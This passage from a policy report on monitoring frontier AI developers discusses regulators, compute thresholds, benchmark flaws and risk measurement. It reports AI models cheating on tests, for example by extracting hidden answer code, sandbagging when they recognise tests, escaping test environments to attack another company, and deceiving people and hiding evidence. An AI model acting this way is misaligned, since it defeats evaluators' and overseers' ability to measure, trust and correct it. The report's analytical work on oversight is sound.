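Only the EU regime combines a right to ask new questions with a heavy fine. Under the American state laws, officials hear about little beyond the events that the laws describe. None of the five regimes requires developers to report their links with other firms, such as the cloud companies that several developers share, although a fault in one of those companies could affect every developer that uses it.

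### An industry-funded regulator

Several people in industry and government want an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices US brokers. FINRA writes rules for its members and examines them, and they have to join and fund it. The SEC supervises FINRA and can change its rules. Google proposed such a body for AI in June 2026, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did the same in July. Bloomberg reported days later that the White House was reviewing a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

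Thomas makes the most detailed case. Membership in the body would be compulsory for any company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the supervising agency could update. The body's staff would examine how developers selected data, trained their models and monitored them after release, and would also examine models for internal use. The body could pay engineers roughly $1 million a year, which Thomas thinks is what they cost. A levy on computing providers, which would pass the cost on to their customers, would fund the body and keep any one developer from threatening its budget.

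He also argues that a private board is now easier to protect from politics than a government agency, because Trump v. Slaughter lets the President dismiss agency heads. Independent members would outnumber industry ones by two or three members, and only the board could remove them. Developers would have a reason to want their rivals examined strictly. If the body neglected its work, the government supervisor could write or enforce rules itself.

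Some of the objections come from people who accept the basic idea. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit rating agencies before 2008. They point out that developers now choose whether to give outsiders access to their models, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A body that relied on such access would see only what companies let it see. Its files would also be a prime target for spies, and allied governments might not trust an American industry body.

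Their remedy is to keep industry money away from the people who write the standards. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Agreements lasting several years would tie funding to access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Thomas's compulsory membership and levy on computing address part of the objection. The objection applies more strongly to Google's plan, because companies would take part voluntarily at first.

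The model's more basic limit for monitoring is that FINRA cannot subpoena anyone but its members. It can require members to hand over records and testify, and can suspend those that refuse. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not even expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body on this model could question a member such as OpenAI, but it could not make a non-member such as Hugging Face describe an attack, and it would depend on its supervisor to get information from developers of foreign models.

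### The case for a public body

A public body could question all AI developers, hold classified information, exchange findings with foreign governments and answer to a legislature. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public from its risks.

Thomas replies on practical grounds that Congress could let an agency pay market salaries, raise its own levy and write rules quickly, but has never given a direct regulator all three powers at once. A new agency could take years to set up. The EU's AI Office shows that a public body can send companies binding questions within weeks of getting the power, but not yet that it can hire enough specialists to check the answers.

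An industry-funded body could probably provide the scarce experts and close contact with developers that examining models requires. Adding up incidents across developers, cloud companies and victims requires less technical skill but broader legal powers, which suits a public body better. Lawmakers could divide the work this way, provided the industry body had to pass its findings to the public one. Without that duty, they would recreate the situation before Lehman failed, when the SEC and the New York Fed did not fully share what they knew about the firm.

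### Borrowing early-warning systems from finance

Since the 1990s the Federal Reserve has had statistical systems that use banks' quarterly reports to estimate which banks are likely to fail within two years. Examiners then visit those banks first. A similar system for AI developers might combine how often a developer's models escaped test environments, their safety test results and how quickly the developer fixed earlier faults.

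False alarms can make it hard to spot serious risks in incident reports. Suppose a body receives 1,000 reports a year, 5 of which are early signs of something serious. A system that catches 80% of the serious cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce 4 useful alerts and about 50 false alarms. Staff could cope with 54 alerts. But if the system wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless reports, they would face about 200 false alarms and could easily miss the useful alerts.

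In finance, officials can estimate such error rates from hundreds of past bank failures. AI has no comparable record, so any thresholds set today would be guesses. The incidents of 2026 could start that record if developers reported minor escapes as well as major ones and officials recorded them all in one format.

Event reports are easier to adapt for AI because firms don't have to predict an event's consequences. A hedge fund adviser has 72 hours to report certain events to the SEC and does not have to judge whether they threaten anyone else. An AI developer could have the same 72 hours to file a report after finding that an agent had connected to a system without permission, and the system's owner could file a corresponding report. After a false alarm, the developer would only have filled out a short form. In July 2026, these reports would have let officials connect the attack on Hugging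 Face to OpenAI's test as soon as both companies had filed.

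## Tests of how well an AI model's risk can be measured

Even if every AI developer reported each incident on time and answered every question truthfully, officials would still have to work out how dangerous each model was. When a bank reports the size of a loan, anyone can add that figure to others, but the bank's value at risk depends on the method used to calculate it. Much of what a developer knows about its model's risk also depends on the method. In 2026, one tester's figure for a single OpenAI model varied more than twentyfold with the scoring rule.

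### Training compute as a stand-in for risk

Lawmakers partly avoided this difficulty by relying on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which they could count. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" unless shown otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that such capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), training a model of that size cost tens of millions of euros at the time, so the threshold excluded most small firms and universities.

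Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, give four reasons for using compute:

- Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable.
- A developer can estimate the figure before training and knows it before release.
- Outsiders, such as the cloud company that supplies the computers, can check it without seeing trade secrets.
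- It rises with cost, so the rules fall on the firms with the most money.

An official can estimate the number of operations used in training from the hardware or from the model. If a developer ran 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip averaged 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the run used about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. For a language model, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens (pieces of text), then by six. A model with 200 billion weights and 9 trillion training tokens comes to about 1.08 × 10²⁵. A developer that had declared 10²⁴ would have to explain why both estimates were about ten times as high. Undeclared training runs are harder to find, and Erben and colleagues suggest monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers.

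### What the threshold misses

Training compute does not include inference, the computation a model uses to answer a question. Many newer models do better if they reason at length or make several attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU threshold, in a model that compensates with more inference. The paper found that none of the regimes it compared attaches any duty to inference.

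Developers can also build on models that others have already trained. *Beyond Training* cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an existing model as ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below the threshold. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

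*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes combining training compute and inference compute by adding their logarithms, with a weight on each. With both weights set to 1, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train and uses 10¹⁴ per answer would score 26 + 14 = 40, as would a model that took 10²⁴ to train and uses 10¹⁶ per answer. The paper calls its measure imperfect. Somebody would have to choose the weights, and customers can often change how much a model computes per answer, so the score would not be fixed before release.

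The threshold also catches more models each year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as the Commission's study, estimated that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 20 months. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision and a way for developers to contest the classification. By April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The European Commission lists the threshold as under review.

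Better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so a compute threshold meant to catch every model above a certain level of danger has to fall as methods improve, while one meant to catch the most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

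Erben and colleagues recommend a training compute threshold that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, though they accept that the link between compute and capability has weakened. Officials can use such a threshold to decide which firms to question, much as they use the size of a bank, but not to judge how dangerous a model is. The AI Office has called training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons.

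The European Commission can also designate a model because of its tested capabilities, its number of users or the tools it can use. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another study for the Commission, which proposes a standard way to count users. Counting users resembles the size criterion for banks and has the same weakness, since a model used only by its developer's staff has almost no reach but may be the most capable in existence.

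### One model and three time horizons

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, based on how long people take, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day.

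The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
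|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

A simplified example shows how much the rule for counting cheating can matter. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the tester discards the four attempts that involved cheating, the model has solved three out of six, or 50%. The same attempts therefore give a 50% time horizon below, above or equal to eight hours, respectively.

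METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, but METR's longest tasks take about a day, so most of that range is extrapolation. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR's highest estimate was about 24 times its lowest, even though the tester, model and attempts were the same. By comparison, when 17 banks assessed the same trading portfolio, the highest capital figure was about three times the lowest.

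No single rule for scoring cheating suits every purpose. An employer who wants honest work would count it as failure, while someone worried about a model that breaks rules to reach its goals should treat it as a finding in itself. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR's independent assessment therefore relied partly on the developer's own figures.

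### One benchmark and two set-ups

The software around a model can affect a test result as much as the scoring does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goal a player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations, as OpenAI designed the model to do. Each row of the table is a setting for how much the model reasons.

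| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A developer ordered to report its score on this benchmark could truthfully give any figure from 17.5% to 99.9%. The higher scores did not cost more. The best run on the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run on the Standard harness.

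Many outlets soon compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8% came from a different harness, the Standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that the site's own coverage had made the same comparison. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

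ARC Prize now publishes both results because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but officials judging danger need something closer to the Provider Adapter, since anyone who misused a model would use it at its strongest. A company selling a model wants its best score known, but it might prefer a common, weaker set-up when a high score would bring stricter rules. Banks with little capital had a similar reason to report low risk, but they had to understate their estimates, while a developer would only have to choose between two accurate scores.

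A near-perfect score also does not measure harm. ARC Prize notes that its games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and clear goals, and it does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

### Faults in the tests

Officials may not avoid these problems by using a popular test with a simple pass mark. OpenAI audited two widely used coding benchmarks of this kind and ended up recommending neither. Both take their tasks from real software projects. A model gets a description of a problem, changes the code and succeeds if the new code passes a set of hidden tests.

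OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because an earlier OpenAI model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some hidden tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as an exact function name, while others checked for unrequested features. If no model could solve those 82 legitimately, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so scores could have stalled even if models kept improving.

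Other errors raised the scores. OpenAI found that every leading model it probed had seen some of the problems or their solutions in training and could reproduce details of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Because some errors lower a score and others raise it, adding a fixed amount cannot correct it.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of those broken, and engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The reviewers looked only at flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445.

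The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model should have scored much above 70%, so some of the broken tasks were probably too easy. The engineers found hidden tests that accepted incomplete work. Copying may also have raised scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

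OpenAI says it uses benchmark results in its safety decisions, so a fault in a test can affect whether it releases a model. The audits suggest that regulators could catch such faults with little effort if they received the tasks and the failed attempts along with the score. OpenAI found the faults by reading those files, and a regulator could have done the same.

### When a model recognises a test

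Even a test without faults may give misleading results if the model can tell that it is a test. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the test environment, though METR did not publish a rate. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites research showing that leading models can sandbag, or deliberately score below their ability, on tests they recognise.

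Suppose a model does something forbidden in 2% of ordinary tasks but never does it when it recognises a test, which happens in 80% of test runs. On average, 1,000 test runs would then produce 4 violations instead of 20. Running 100,000 tests would only measure the wrong rate, 0.4%, more precisely. If the testers knew how often the model recognised a test, they could divide 0.4% by the 20% of runs in which it did not and recover the true 2%. But they would usually estimate this by reading the model's written reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there. If the model recognised every test, the measured rate would be zero, however often it broke the rule in ordinary tasks.

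Tests can also overstate risk, because a model may break rules in an artificial exercise that it would follow in real work. METR notes that the wording of its instructions may have influenced how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. Testers can compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect it is being tested, but most of those records are available only to the developer.

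METR considers obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the developer would also detect something worse. METR would be more worried if a later model showed far less of it, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A monitoring body that saw reported violations fall would therefore need to know whether the developer had trained the model against its own monitoring system. METR says a conventional test before release cannot establish that.

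### What finance has that AI lacks

Banks' risk models are often wrong, but supervisors can check daily value-at-risk (VaR) estimates against results from about 250 trading days a year, and loan-risk estimates against thousands of defaults. The worst AI risks have no such record. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that advocates building the means to pause AI development, contrasts AI with aviation, where long experience of accidents makes risk measurable.

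A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that AI developers have estimated their models' risks accurately. Suppose 50 advanced models are each in use for a year, and every developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will cause a catastrophe. If the developers are right, there will almost certainly be no catastrophe. If the true chance is 1 in 100 for each model, and the models' risks are independent, there is still about a 60% chance of no catastrophe, even though the estimates were a hundred times too low.

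Finance also has a common unit. The fund's five loans of 8 add up to 40 because each is an amount of money, but adding the 11-hour time horizons of five models doesn't give a meaningful total. Mehta proposes Effective Compute-at-Risk, which multiplies a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many systems and people it can affect. An assessor who chose 0.5 and 0.1 would count 5% of the compute, and one who chose 0.8 and 0.5 would count 40%. Mehta compares the result to banks' risk-weighted assets, which are also estimates. The factors are relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models at the time, so a model's score can fall because a competitor released a more autonomous one. Models can still be ranked, but the total risk is hard to track over time.

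The same model can also be much more dangerous in one setting than in another. Most companies add safeguards that make a model refuse certain requests, so a test of the protected model measures the model and its safeguards together. Similarly, LTCM's banks reported their exposures after subtracting collateral, which made the exposures look close to zero. A regulator also needs the result without safeguards, because someone may steal the model or get around the safeguards. OpenAI gave METR access to both the normal version of GPT-5.6 Sol and one it called "railfree".

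Timing is another difficulty. US banks file call reports quarterly, but an AI developer may replace its model between one report and the next. Erben and colleagues note that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. Mehta would measure AI trends over weeks or a few quarters, instead of the several years bank regulators use.

Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. Mehta argues that oversight should start with this internal use, since regulation applies mainly to products. He also describes a risk that tests of single models would miss, which is that a way around one company's safeguards could work on similar models elsewhere before anyone can respond.

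### Where testing has worked

Tests have still given useful warnings. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and exploited the test environment. OpenAI had recorded incidents of the same general kind in its own use of the model, including attempts to deceive people, get around restrictions and hide evidence. METR published its report on 26 June, about two weeks before the start of the test from which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. An official who had read the report would have had good reason to ask how OpenAI isolated its tests, although the report did not predict the attack.

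After testing GPT-5, METR also forecast that small improvements on similar models were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models that escape control. It checked this by testing a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a time horizon of 162 minutes (range 75 to 350), in line with the trend. This is modest evidence, because METR predicted another test result, not a real-world event. The result does suggest that time horizons were more dependable when models cheated less.

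AI testers also have an advantage over bank supervisors, because they can repeat their experiments. Supervisors cannot rerun the 2008 financial crisis with one bank removed, but a tester can give the same model the same task a thousand times, change one setting and read everything the model wrote. OpenAI found the faults in its benchmarks this way, and ARC Prize was able to measure the effect of a harness.

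Deep access makes such work far more informative. OpenAI let METR see the model's unedited reasoning, shared the internal incidents and answered questions about its safety claims. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers had to approve its report. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information, and that the public should not treat the exercise as formal oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). A law could give such evaluators access without letting the developer decide what they publish.

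Incident reports are a second source of evidence about risk, and they do not depend on tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends a system for collecting them, because even perfect safety policies cannot prevent every harm. Comparing developers' counts requires knowing how many sessions each had and what share it examined. If one developer reports 40 incidents in 10 million sessions and another reports 5 in 1 million, the second has the higher reported rate, 5 per million against 4. If the first examined every session and the second only half, the second's true rate may be about 10 per million. A count can also rise because a developer has started to look harder, so it would be a mistake to punish a developer for the increase alone.

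### What to demand from a developer

The demands below cover what a monitoring body could usefully ask one developer about its models. The answers are invented. A countable item is a fact the developer can look up, a testable item is a result someone else could reproduce, and a judgement is an opinion that nobody can yet verify.

| Demand | Kind | Example of an answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
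| Training compute for each model, with the chips and dates | Countable | 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations; 10,000 chips for 30 days | Calculate it both ways; ask the cloud company |
| Every version in use, including internal ones | Countable | Nine versions, three of them internal | Inspect the developer's systems |
| Users, running copies and the tools they can reach | Countable | 4 million users; 2,000 agents with internet access | Sample the usage records |
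| Cloud companies and other shared suppliers | Countable | Two cloud companies, 70% and 30% of computing | Ask the suppliers |
| Unauthorised connections to other systems, and sessions searched | Countable | 12 in 3 million sessions | Match them with the owners' reports |
| Scores on a named test, on a common set-up and the developer's strongest | Testable | 41% and 78% | Run both again |
| Success at a dangerous task, with and without safeguards | Testable | 3% and 55% | Repeat both with full access |
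| Attempts that the developer classed as cheating | Testable | 46 of 1,000 | Have outsiders classify a sample |
| Rate of forbidden behaviour in tests and in ordinary work | Testable | 0.4% and 2% | Apply one definition to both sets of records |
| Chance of a catastrophe in the next year | Judgement | "Very unlikely" | Compare the reasons with those of other developers |
| Whether the safeguards justify releasing the model | Judgement | "Yes, with monitoring" | Read what the decision-makers had in front of them |

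Countable items still need careful definitions. "Unauthorised connection" should include cases where an agent reaches a system without permission but does no damage, and the demand should require the developer to search its old test runs, as Anthropic did. Asking every developer to name its suppliers would let officials see, for example, that five companies rely on the same data centre, even if each considers only its own use of it.

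When officials demand information that can be tested, they should specify the model version, harness, reasoning setting and rule for scoring cheating. Asking for "the model's time horizon" would let a developer in OpenAI's position choose between 11 hours and 270 hours. Officials should preferably ask for every attempt, with cheating marked, so that they can apply each scoring rule themselves. If they have the access that the European Commission can demand, they should also rerun a few tests without announcing which ones.

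Officials can usefully ask a developer to judge how likely a harm is, as long as nobody combines that judgement with measured counts. They could ask the developer to explain its judgement and name the evidence that would change it, such as a successful theft in a security test or a rise in the rate of forbidden behaviour above 3%. If the developer answered "very unlikely" in March and the rate reached 4% in June, it would have to explain any decision to keep that answer. A confidential answer would be easier to defend, because American courts are wary of making firms publish opinions.
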